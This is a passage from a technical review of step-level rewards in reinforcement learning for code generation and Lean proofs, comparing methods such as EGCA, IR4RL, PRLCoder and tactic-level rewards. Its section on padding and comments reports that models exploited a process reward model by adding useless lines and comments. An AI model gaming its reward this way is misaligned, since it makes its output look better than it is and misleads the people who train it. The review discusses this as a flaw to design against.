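where $|\mathcal{T}_{k^*}|$ is the number of tokens in the span. In the correct and constraint classes, every token gets $A_i$ divided by the length of the program. In all four classes the weights add up to $A_i$. If the interval program has an advantage of −0.2, spreading it evenly gives each of the 200 tokens −0.001. If EGCA finds line 12 and that line has ten tokens, each of them gets −0.02 and the other 190 get nothing. (Whether this biases the gradient is a separate question from whether line 12 is the right place.)

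The formula seems to go wrong when a faulty program scores above its group's mean. EGCA's reward is the share of tests passed, provided the program meets the constraints. Suppose the interval program passes 90% of the tests and the group's mean is 60%. Its advantage is +0.3, and the formula puts all of it on line 12, which makes the bug more likely. Spreading the advantage evenly would also reinforce the bug, but with a twentieth of the weight per token. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss this case, although they designed the method for programs with one small bug.

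### What the location adds

EGCA raised a 6.7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 78.6% to 82.1%, while GRPO raised it to 79.0%. The gap between the two methods is about five of the 164 problems. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, EGCA scored 68.9% and GRPO 67.4%. A score near 80% on 164 problems has a standard error of about three points, so EGCA's lead on HumanEval could partly be luck, though testing both models on the same problems removes some of the noise.

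Tests that put the weight in the wrong place provide better evidence. When EGCA put the whole advantage on a random executed block, its scores fell to 79.6% on HumanEval and 67.1% on MBPP, close to GRPO's. Using the last difference instead of the earliest gave 80.2% and 67.5%. These results suggest that concentrating the weight is not enough by itself, although the HumanEval gap between the random block and the earliest difference is only about four problems.

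Kumar and colleagues also tested for teacher leakage, in which the model simply learns solutions from the stronger model that helps to train it. Fine-tuning on code written by the teacher gave 60.9% on HumanEval, worse than no training. Using the teacher's judgment as the reward gave 76.3%. These results make plain imitation an unlikely explanation.

Their third control is less convincing. It used a small debugger that could solve only 70.7% of HumanEval. The trained model reached 78.9%, and they take the 8.2-point difference as evidence against leakage, but the model had already scored 78.6% before training. With this debugger, EGCA was no better than GRPO on HumanEval and was worse on MBPP, where it scored 66.1%. The debugger used for the main result scores 84.8% on HumanEval, more than the model it helped train. The gain therefore seems to require a debugger that is good at programming.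 The constraints in the prompt may also have helped, since they come from a correct solution and the GRPO baseline didn't have them.

The method needs correct solutions, which are available for programming exercises but not for open-ended requests. A program that passes every test but breaks a listed constraint gets a reward of 0, so training will usually make it less likely. Kumar and colleagues suggest skipping the constraint check for programs that pass all the tests, which seems clearly right. They also recommend EGCA for the later stages of training, because the trace comparison has little to compare when most of a model's programs crash.

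### When the mistake is missing code

The bug in the median function could also be described as a missing line for even-length lists, since every existing line is fine. A penalty can make an existing token less likely, but a missing line has no tokens to penalize. Missing code is common in web pages, where a button may do nothing because the model never wrote a click handler.

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses successful actions to decide which code to reweight. When a click or other action works, the browser's record of function calls shows which code produced the result. The method adjusts that code's weight by a factor $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the function's depth in the call chain, so deeper code gets a smaller adjustment. It then rescales the weights so that their average over the page still equals the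 page's advantage. Code outside these records keeps its baseline weight, so the method never guesses which line caused a failed action.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) starts from the failures and selects code more broadly. For each requirement a page fails to meet, the training environment identifies code that may be responsible, then adds related code, such as the enclosing function, the functions it calls, and any code that reads or changes the same variables. The method puts the directly implicated tokens and the related tokens in separate sets, which it uses to construct token weights. The broader selection is less likely to miss the faulty code but will also include more code that didn't cause the failure.

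### Programs that run before they are finished

Some kinds of program can be scored at every step of training without a reference solution or a debugger. SVG is a text format for graphics, and TikZ is a language for drawing figures in scientific documents. In both, each command adds something to a picture, so an unfinished program draws part of it. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, use this property to train models to write code that reproduces a given image.

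After each drawing command, their software adds whatever closing syntax the unfinished program needs, renders it, and scores how closely the result matches the target image. If $F_j$ is the score after command $j$, the step reward is the change

$$\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$$

A command often prepares for a later one, so each token also gets a share of the changes that follow it:

$$A_t^{\text{process}} = \sum_{j:\, b_j \ge t} \lambda^{\,b_j - t}\, \Delta_j$$

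Here $b_j$ is the position of the last token of command $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly credit fades with distance. The best value for SVG was 0.9 per token. A command ends about every seven tokens, so a change one command later counts roughly half as much.

Suppose a model draws a thin black ring by drawing a black disc and then covering its middle with a smaller white disc. The score might go from 0.5 to 0.3 after the black disc and to 0.9 after the white one, so the step rewards are −0.2 and +0.6. If the white disc comes seven tokens later, the last token of the black disc's command gets −0.2 + 0.48 × 0.6 ≈ +0.09. If it comes thirty tokens later, that token gets about −0.17, and training penalizes a useful command. A larger $\lambda$ would avoid this, but it would give tokens more credit for later changes they did not contribute to.

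The full method multiplies this term by a constant (10 for SVG) and adds GRPO's usual advantage for the finished picture. The table shows the average program length and the similarity to the target image, scored from 0 to 100 with a different measure for each language.

| Training | SVG illustrations: similarity | SVG illustrations: tokens | TikZ: similarity | TikZ: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
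| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 11,300 | 80.4 | 1,300 |
| Outcome reward only | 92.9 | 5,700 | 84.2 | 1,000 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 97.5 | 2,500 | 86.9 | 600 |

People comparing SVG drawings preferred the full method's result to that of outcome-only training 74% of the time. With step rewards alone, the SVG score was 95.9, well above the score for the outcome reward alone. For TikZ, 30% of the way through training, the score was 81.1 with step rewards alone and 80.9 with the outcome reward alone. The combination scored 83.8, so the benefit for TikZ came from using both.

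Rendering and scoring the unfinished drawings took about half of each training step. When Kaduri and colleagues gave both methods the same training time, the full method still led by 97.2 to 92.9 on SVG and by 85.9 to 84.2 on TikZ. The fading credit probably made the programs shorter, because it favours early progress. An explicit length penalty also shortened the programs from outcome-only training, but no setting they tried matched the full method's image quality.

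These gains look more solid than EGCA's, although the scores aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that IR4RL measures the effect of every command in every response, while EGCA has to infer one faulty span and does this for about a third of its samples.

Most unfinished code doesn't produce anything like a partial picture that can be compared with the target. After the first two lines of the median function, Python can display a sorted list, but the target is a single number, and there is no natural way to measure how close the list is to that number. Judging those lines requires finishing the program, for instance by having a model complete it several times.

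## Labelling lines by completing or altering the program

Tests check what a program returns, so they give little information about a half-written one. If the median function stops after `m = s[n//2]`, Python runs it without an error, but the function returns `None` and fails every test. A prefix without any mistake would fail too. A prefix that stops in the middle of an expression doesn't compile.

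There are two ways round this. One is to have a model write the missing part, which gives the tests a whole program to run. The other is to start from a correct program, alter one line, and see whether the tests still pass. Both methods described here then train a PRM on the resulting labels, so that reinforcement learning needs only the PRM's predictions. (Other methods skip the PRM and turn the sampled completions directly into advantages.)

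### Searching for the first bad line

Dai and colleagues at ByteDance label a line +1 if any of up to 20 completions from that line passes the tests, and −1 otherwise. They use a binary search that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed for written maths in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*.

In their five-line example, the search starts in the middle, with the prefix that ends at line 3. One of its completions passes, so the first bad line must be line 4 or 5. The search then tries the prefix that ends at line 4, and all 20 completions fail. Lines 1 to 3 therefore get +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1, although the search tested only two prefixes. It stops sampling at the first success, so this takes between 21 and 40 completions. For a program with $T$ lines, the search tests at most

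$$\lfloor \log_2 T \rfloor + 1$$

prefixes, which is three for five lines and seven for a hundred.

The shortcut assumes that every extension of a bad prefix is also bad. This is true if "bad" means that no correct completion exists, but the search treats a prefix as bad when 20 sampled completions fail, which does not rule out a correct one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the search requires "no false positives or negatives".

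Suppose a twenty-line program contains its key idea on line 11 and a bug on line 18. When the model completes the program from line 10, it rarely produces the key idea and finishes correctly only 5% of the time. All 20 completions then fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they do, the search never tests the second half of the program and gives −1 to line 10 and everything after it, including the line with the key idea.

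### Good prefixes that the model can't finish

Dai and colleagues give an example in which this seems to have happened. The task is to find the shortest string that doesn't occur inside any password on a list, choosing the alphabetically first if there are several. The model's program reads the list, defines a helper function, and then starts a second function with `def generate_strong_password():`. The search accepts everything before that header and rejects the header itself. But the header can't be a mistake, because a correct function could follow it. The model failed to write such a function in 20 attempts.

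The trained PRM gives the header +0.87 and the line after it +0.93. Its scores turn negative only where the function starts checking candidate passwords. That is much closer to the real fault, which is that the function tries only single letters. A PRM learns from many programs, so it can average out some errors in individual labels. This is only one example, though, and averaging can't remove an error that most labels share.

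*SCAN* measured this problem by having four models complete prefixes of maths solutions in which people had marked the first error. Labels that put the error too early came mostly from questions the completing model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that put the error too late came mostly from questions the model usually solved, because it could repair the mistake. Using a stronger model to complete the prefixes therefore replaces some labels that are too early with labels that are too late.

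As a partial remedy, *SCAN* divides a prefix's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If the model solves a question 20% of the time from the start, a prefix that it completes correctly 20% of the time scores 1. This change, together with more selective data and softer labels just before the error, raised the F1 score for finding errors from 19.9 to 59.1.

Giving a positive label after a single success causes a different problem. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems that include images, found that positive labels based on very few successes act like flipped labels in training, because those completions often succeed by correcting an earlier mistake. One success proves that a prefix is recoverable, but it is weak evidence that the prefix's last line is good.

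### From labels to rewards

Dai and colleagues sampled programs at four points in an ordinary PPO run, so that the PRM would see the kinds of code the model writes as it improves. They then tried the PRM in two roles. As a source of step rewards, it adds a reward at the end of each line:

$$r_m = \frac{\lambda}{T}\, s_m$$

Here $s_m$ is the PRM's score for the prefix ending at line $m$, between −1 and 1, and $T$ is the number of lines. The factor $\lambda$ is 0.25 if the program fails its tests and 0.025 if it passes. The usual 0/1 outcome reward stays in place. The total reward is therefore at most 0.25 for a failed program and at least 0.975 for a correct one, so the PRM can't raise a failed program's reward above a correct one's.

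The PRM also initializes PPO's critic. This makes sense because both networks predict how well a prefix is likely to turn out. The table gives pass@1 for each arrangement.

| Role of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Critic's starting point | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
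| Step rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using both beat the plain run in all six comparisons, but most of the gains are small. On LiveCodeBench, which has 612 problems, the gains are about 16 problems for Qwen and 10 for Doubao-Lite, ByteDance's own model. The standard error of a score near 28% on this benchmark is about 1.8 points, or 11 problems. Scores on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems barely changed. The benefit came from responses longer than 100 tokens, and on shorter ones the effect was neutral or slightly negative.

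The results for the critic are also hard to interpret, because none of the four arrangements separates the effect of the line labels from the effect of earlier training as a critic. The PRM began as the critic from the earlier PPO run, so a critic that starts from the PRM has already had that training.

### Fewer labels, better results

The PRM's training data mattered more than its role. Dai and colleagues sorted programs into those that passed at once, those that failed but had at least one good prefix, and those for which the search found no good prefix. They trained PRMs on different selections of these programs and used each PRM to train Doubao-Lite.

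Training the PRM on all the data gave a LiveCodeBench score of 26.9%, below the 28.2% without a PRM. Removing problems on which every program was hopeless gave 27.8%, and keeping only problems with mixed results gave 26.9%. The score improved, to 29.8%, only when the data was limited to failed programs with a good prefix, which made up 42% of the total.

Dai and colleagues' explanation is that a PRM learns little beyond memorization from problems where every program passes or every program fails. Wrong labels are probably another reason. When the search finds no good prefix, it labels every line −1, even a harmless first line such as `n = int(input())`. Such a label mostly means the problem is too hard for the model. Lines labelled −1 made up 44% of the full data but only 13% of the selection that worked.

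### Padding and comments

A PRM that rewards every good line also rewards writing more lines. Dai and colleagues saw models exploit this, so they divided the reward by the number of lines. The models could still collect rewards by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code, so they gave comments a label of 0 when training the PRM. The small $\lambda$ for programs that pass has a similar purpose, since it limits how much a higher PRM score adds to a correct program's reward.

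Dividing by length limits the incentive to pad a program but doesn't remove it. Suppose a ten-line program goes wrong at line 6, and the PRM gives +1 to the five lines before the error and −1 to the rest, for an average of 0. If the model inserts ten useless but harmless assignments before the error, 15 lines get +1 and 5 get −1, so the average rises to 0.5 and the program's reward rises from 0 to 0.125.

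### Changing one line of a correct program

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels lines by altering the program instead of completing it. Its method, PRLCoder, requires a correct solution for each training problem. It labels every line of that solution as good, then uses a stronger model, the teacher, to alter the lines one at a time. Some alterations ("mutations") should change what the line does, and others ("refactorings") should keep its function. After each alteration, PRLCoder puts the new line back among the original ones and runs the whole program. It labels the altered line good if all the tests pass and bad otherwise. The PRM's input includes only the code up to and including that line.

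A correct version of the median function shows what these labels measure.

```python
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = s[n//2]
    return (s[(n-1)//2] + m) / 2
```

If the teacher changes line 2 to `s = xs`, the function no longer sorts the list and fails a test such as [3, 1, 2], so the line is correctly labelled bad. If the teacher instead changes line 3 to `m = s[(n-1)//2]`, the function returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so this line is labelled bad too. But the new line 3 could be part of a correct program if the program ended with `return (m + s[n//2]) / 2`. It failed only because it didn't fit the original line 4, which the PRM isn't given. A "bad" label therefore means that the line doesn't work with the rest of one particular solution.

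Whether a line is labelled "good" depends on the tests. If every test uses a list of odd length, the program passes with line 4 changed to `return m`. Ye and colleagues found such cases in MBPP, which has three tests per problem, and used a model to write more tests to cover every path through the code.

In mutation testing, software engineers deliberately insert small bugs and count how many the tests catch (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026, *RM -RF*). They treat a bug that the tests miss as evidence of weak tests, whereas PRLCoder would label it a good line. Bruches and colleagues also warn that coverage alone doesn't reliably show whether tests can find real bugs, so the extra MBPP tests may not have solved the problem.

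The labelled code also differs from the code the PRM must score during reinforcement learning. In the training data, a faulty line always comes last and follows correct code, but the PRM must also score all the lines a model writes after its first mistake.

### What PRLCoder gained

In a February 2025 preprint, Ye and colleagues trained PRLCoder, a 770-million-parameter model, using PPO with a reward at the end of each line. The process reward model that supplied these rewards recognized 84% of good lines in held-out examples but only 65% of bad ones. On 100 MBPP problems, training with line rewards raised pass@1 from 18.0% to 18.7%, while training with an outcome reward model, which scores whole programs, raised it to 20.1%. With 80 attempts per problem, line rewards raised the share of problems solved from 60.3% to 63.8%, while the outcome reward model lowered it to 57.9%.

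The published version, from November 2025, uses a 6.7-billion-parameter model and adds direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO, which needs no PRM, trains the model on pairs of code pieces that follow the same prefix, one labelled good and one bad, and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. The table shows pass@1 on APPS+.

| Training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1 |
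| Imitating correct solutions | 30.0 |
| StepCoder, as reported in its own paper | 36.1 |
| PRLCoder: PPO with a PRM, labels by line | 35.2 |
| PRLCoder: DPO, labels by line | 36.7 |
| PRLCoder: DPO, labels by block | 38.8 |

The version with step rewards from a PRM did slightly worse than StepCoder, which uses no PRM. Ye and colleagues blame the PRM, whose accuracy was about 75%. They suspect that unimportant lines interfered with its training and that long prefixes made it hard to assign rewards. Their PPO reward consists only of the PRM's score and a penalty for drifting from the original model. It includes no test results, so nothing corrects the PRM when it is wrong. They guard against comments by instructing the model not to write any.

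The best result came from labelling blocks (groups of statements with a specific function) without using a PRM. These labels seem useful, but the gain is weak evidence for step rewards. Some of the gain may also come from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote many of the altered pieces. Imitating the original solutions raised the score by only 0.9 points, but that comparison didn't include the teacher's code.

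### Larger steps and cheaper labels

*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scores whole functions instead of lines, because a long program can have hundreds of lines and a single line often means little. It also corrects the completion labels, which are much less certain than the test results of finished programs. It adjusts each label so that a PRM trained on the adjusted labels better predicts whether finished programs pass their tests.

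The PRM was used to choose the best of eight finished programs, but not for reinforcement learning. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, this raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 77.1% to 80.9%. Without the label correction, the score was 80.2%, or about one problem fewer.

Labelling steps may not require completions. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes labels from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. It measures confidence in a step by how strong and steady these routing choices are. A PRM trained on these labels matched or beat one trained on completion labels in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, including code generation on HumanEval. The PRM was used to decide where a model should restart an answer, so it is an open question whether such labels would also work as training rewards.

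Better labels may not make PRMs accurate enough to trust on their own. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a PRM to judge the steps a model takes when writing tests to expose bugs. The PRM was right on 77% of the steps that people had checked.

Several methods now rely more directly on running the code. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes trained PRMs for their expensive data and misaligned rewards, and uses execution to judge intermediate attempts. *DiDPO* (2026), a method for coding agents, finds edits that recur across several attempts at the same task and assigns them credit based on the attempts' test results. It therefore needs neither a PRM nor the correct solution that Kumar and colleagues compare against, but it can only compare edits that the model makes more than once.

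## Tactic-level rewards from the Lean proof checker

Lean checks each tactic as it runs, so a training system can judge a tactic without finishing the proof or comparing it with a correct one. To judge one line of an unfinished Python function, the system has to finish the function or compare it with a correct one. Most provers have trained without this step-level feedback. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the typical reward in theorem proving as binary and given only for completed proofs.

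### One proof attempt

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* includes Lean's record of a short proof that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 gives y = −3x + 2. A hypothesis named `h` defines y as the function −3x + 5.

| Tactic | What it does | Goal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| `intro x` | picks an arbitrary x | `y x - 3 = -3 * x + 2` |
| `rw [h]` | replaces y with its definition | `(fun x => -3 * x + 5) x - 3 = -3 * x + 2` |
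| `ring` | proves the equation by algebra | none |

Lean parses the text into a syntax tree, which shows where each tactic starts and ends. During elaboration it runs the tactics in order and records the goals before and after each one. The record for this proof has four entries instead of three, because Lean lists the `h` inside `rw [h]` separately. Training software therefore needs a rule for what counts as a tactic.

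Suppose a model writes `omega` just before `ring`. `omega` proves linear arithmetic statements about whole numbers, but this goal is about real numbers, so `omega` fails and Lean logs an error at its position. Lean then normally abandons the rest of the block, so `ring` never runs and has no logged error. A program that treats any tactic without a logged error as valid would count `ring` as valid.

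When no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof. An empty goal list alone isn't enough to justify a reward. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that Lean's read-eval-print loop accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every proof their system finds as standalone Lean code and verify it again.

### From verdicts to token weights

Kim and Yun turn Lean's report into a score $\varphi$ for each tactic:

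$$\varphi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the whole proof succeeds} \\ -0.05 & \text{the proof fails, and the tactic comes before the first error} \\ -0.1 & \text{the proof fails, and the tactic is the first error or comes after it} \end{cases}$$

In the faulty proof above, `intro x` and `rw [h]` get −0.05, while `omega` and `ring` get −0.1. Kim and Yun mark everything after the first error as wrong because a language model writes from left to right, so the later tactics continue an invalid prefix. That reasoning fits `ring`, which never ran, but it applies less well to a proof that treats several cases separately. Lean can log an error in one case and still check the next, where the tactics may be valid.

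The next step is to subtract the group's success rate, $\bar r$, and add the result to GRPO's usual advantage $A_i$, but only on the first token of each tactic:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \begin{cases} \varphi_{i,k} - \bar r & \text{if } t \text{ is the first token of tactic } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, and so part of the choice of strategy. The table applies the formula to a group of four proofs, one of which succeeds. As before, the success rate is 0.25, and GRPO's advantages are 1.73 for the successful proof and −0.58 for each failed one.

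| Token | GRPO part | Tactic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic, successful proof | 1.73 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 2.48 |
| First token of a tactic before the first error | −0.58 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of a tactic from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token, successful proof | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Any other token, failed proof | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

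Valid and faulty tactics in a failed proof differ by only 0.05, while a tactic in the successful proof is more than 3 above both. Most of the added weight repeats the outcome. Replacing the tactic scores with the plain outcome reward (1 or 0) would make the tactic part +0.75 in the successful proof and −0.25 in the failed ones. Lean's verdicts on individual tactics change these values by −0.05 or −0.10.

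Every tactic after the first error in a proof gets −0.93, whether it is a good choice or a bad one, so the model can't learn from this penalty which tactic to write there. The useful comparison is between tactics at the first error itself, where a different one might have been valid.

Lean's feedback on tactics matters more when all four proofs fail. GRPO's advantages and the success rate are then 0, so valid tactics get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.10, and the group still produces an update. A model that proves a theorem in 10% of its attempts will fail all four about 66% of the time. However, no token in such a group gets a positive weight. The penalty of 0.05 that all tactics share roughly cancels on average, just as subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the update mostly reflects the remaining 0.05 gap between valid and faulty tactics.

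Kim and Yun count a proof that exceeds the time limit as a failure and set its tactic rewards to 0. Under the formula as written, each of its tactics then gets −0.58 − 0.25 = −0.83. Oddly, this is a milder penalty than the −0.88 for a valid tactic in a proof that Lean rejects within the time limit.

### What Kim and Yun found

They trained two provers with 7 billion parameters each, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had first fine-tuned on 500,000 proofs from STP's dataset. Both wrote Lean code directly, without reasoning in words first. Reinforcement learning used 10,000 statements from the same dataset, with four proofs per statement and a limit of 15 seconds per proof. It took less than a day on four GPUs.

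The provers were tested on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 competition-style problems, and on ProofNet, whose test set has 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks. The table gives the results for STP-Lean as percentages, with standard deviations.

| Training | MiniF2F, pass@64 | ProofNet, pass@32 | ProofNet, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
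| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 18.3 ± 0 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |

On MiniF2F, the model trained with both rewards solved about three more problems than GRPO and six more than the original model. Tactic rewards alone brought almost no improvement. Kim and Yun attribute this to tactic rewards giving dense feedback but no overall objective, so that training settles too early. On ProofNet, the model trained with both rewards solved about two more problems than GRPO at pass@32 and the same number at pass@64.

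The effect on the DeepSeek prover was smaller. Its MiniF2F score at pass@64 was 57.2% before training, 57.4% with GRPO, and 57.8% with either tactic rewards alone or both rewards, a difference of one problem from GRPO. On ProofNet, the prover scored 17.6% with GRPO and 18.5% with both rewards.

These differences are small for a benchmark with unstable results. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained the same DeepSeek prover with GRPO on 9,600 problems, a similar scale. They found the MiniF2F test results so inconsistent at that scale that they mostly used 200 held-out problems instead. Kim and Yun describe their ± figures only as standard deviations and mention no repeated training runs. The figures probably reflect random variation in sampling proofs from one trained model, and retraining the model could change the scores by more.

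He et al. also found that GRPO improved their prover's results up to pass@16, but that with many more attempts the trained prover did worse than the model before GRPO. This may be why GRPO with only outcome rewards barely changed STP-Lean's pass@32 score on MiniF2F, from 55.9% to 55.7%. Using both outcome and tactic-level rewards gave 57.1%.

Stronger provers might respond differently. Kripner and Straka cite a MiniF2F score of 99.6% for Seed-Prover, a much larger system that reasons before it writes Lean. Most of the strongest provers now reason at length in words, and Kim and Yun leave open how to design step rewards for proofs that include such reasoning.

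### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and Yun changed one part of the method at a time and retrained STP-Lean.

| Variant | MiniF2F, pass@32 | MiniF2F, pass@64 | ProofNet, pass@32 | ProofNet, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic part on every token | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic part on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
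| First token plus the most uncertain 10% | 56.4 ± 0.2 | 57.1 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Success rate not subtracted | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Equal penalties (−0.1 and −0.1) | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| Wider gap (−0.05 and −0.5) | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |

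In the row with equal penalties, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so the tactic part depends only on whether the whole proof succeeded (timeouts aside), and Lean's verdicts on single tactics have no effect. This variant scored 58.7% on MiniF2F at pass@64, about one problem fewer than the full method, and slightly more than the full method at pass@32. Most of the gain over GRPO on MiniF2F therefore seems to come from giving the outcome extra weight on the names of tactics. The verdicts may have helped on ProofNet, where the full method solved about two more problems than this variant.

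Widening the gap between the penalties for valid and faulty tactics from 0.05 to 0.45 left the MiniF2F scores unchanged and slightly lowered the ProofNet scores. This also suggests that the benefit doesn't come from finding the faulty tactic, since a gap nine times as large should then have helped more. Kim and Yun read these two rows more favourably, arguing that a gap between the penalties makes the method more robust because equal penalties helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

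Where the tactic part goes seems to matter more. Unless it was placed on the first token alone, the MiniF2F score at pass@64 was no better than GRPO's 57.9%. Putting it on every token also gives a ten-token tactic ten times as much in total, which could explain that variant's lower score. The last-token variant uses the same total as the full method but scored only 57.5%, which supports Kim and Yun's view that the credit belongs on the choice of tactic.

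Removing the first-error rule lowered all four scores, and three of them fell slightly below the scores with equal penalties. If that small difference isn't noise, putting verdicts in the wrong places does more harm than giving no verdicts.

Kim and Yun also tried time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because too many correct proofs timed out. The 15-second limit gave the best balance, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit steers the model towards shorter proofs, which are less likely to contain errors.

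Predicting Lean's verdicts may be a better way to save time than setting a short time limit. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains models to make these predictions and combines them with completed Lean checks. This cut the time for a GRPO step by about 31% and left the final MiniF2F pass@1 nearly unchanged. Spending the same scoring time on Lean alone, with a shorter limit, gave lower pass@1 and pass@32 scores.

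### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun give an example of what their scores miss. A problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b)) \quad \text{for all integers } a, b.$$

The function f must be either zero everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. The trained model wrote out the equation for all nine pairs of a and b from 0, 1 and 2, simplified the results, and called the `omega` tactic, which failed.

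The nine equations are true, but they cover only a few values of f, so they can't determine f everywhere. `omega` also can't handle an unknown function or statements about all integers. A working proof keeps b general. Setting a = 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b) = f(f(b+1)). Setting a = 0 and replacing b with b + 1 gives f(0) + 2f(b+1) = f(f(b+1)). The right-hand sides are equal, so f(b+1) − f(b) is the same for every b, and f is therefore linear.

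Lean reported its first error at `omega`, so `omega` scored −0.1 and the nine useless equations before it scored −0.05, the same as a good opening would have. The rest of the attempt, which deals with the converse, came after the error and so scored −0.1 regardless of whether it was correct. Kim and Yun motivate their scores as a rough stand-in for changes in the chance of completing the proof. Here the model probably lost that chance when it started trying small numbers, long before Lean reported an error.

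Successful proofs also contain useless tactics, and these score 1. For example, one proof that Kim and Yun present as an improvement begins by deriving 0 ≤ 1 + 2x, which the theorem already assumes.

*NanoProof*, a small prover that searches for a proof one tactic at a time, gives some idea of how common this is. In a representative run, 18% of the tactics that Lean would otherwise have accepted only led back to a goal already on the path. Among proofs longer than one tactic, 59% contained at least one unneeded tactic. Kripner and Straka's software rejects circular tactics during the search and prunes unneeded ones before a proof becomes training data. It finds the unneeded ones by removing a tactic and checking in Lean whether the rest of the proof still works. These rates may be higher or lower for models that write a whole proof at once.

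### Rewarding features of successful proofs

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried to use Lean's record to reward good proofs more than merely correct ones. It tested three additions to the reward for success:

- the number of tactics in the proof
- the average "power" of the tactics, from a fixed list that ranks tactics such as `ring` and `linarith` highly because they can replace many manual steps
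- the share of open goals that a tactic removes, $\max(0,\ 1 - g_{\text{after}}/g_{\text{before}})$, where $g$ is the number of open goals

The last of these rewards can give no credit to tactics that the proof depends on. In the proof about the shifted line, `intro x` and `rw [h]` each leave one goal open, so they score 0. `ring` scores 1, although it can finish the proof only because of the other two.

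The experiment started from a prover that solved 63.1% of MiniF2F at pass@32. The scores after training were:

| Reward | MiniF2F, pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4 |
| With number of tactics | 69.2 |
| With power of tactics | 68.0 |
| With removal of goals | 67.2 |

The largest gain is two problems and the largest loss is three. Even the gain is hard to interpret, because the paper says fewer tactics often mean a better proof, but its formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

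None of this tests whether finding the faulty step helps. The additions apply only to successful proofs, so every failed proof gets the same reward no matter where its error is. They are also part of a single reward for the whole proof, which the estimator spreads over all tokens.

The same system improved more when the model received Lean's error messages as text. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score from 63.1% to 65.5%, while training the model to read Lean's message and revise its proof raised it to 68.4%. Some of that gain comes from having a second attempt, since the first attempts alone scored 64.7%.

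### A cost for every tactic

Another way to discourage useless tactics is to penalize every tactic. *Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of one per tactic, as AlphaProof does. Its prover, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters and solves 79.9% of MiniF2F at pass@32. Here, pass@32 means 32 separate searches per problem, each of which can try thousands of tactics, so the result isn't comparable with Kim and Yun's scores for 32 or 64 written proofs.

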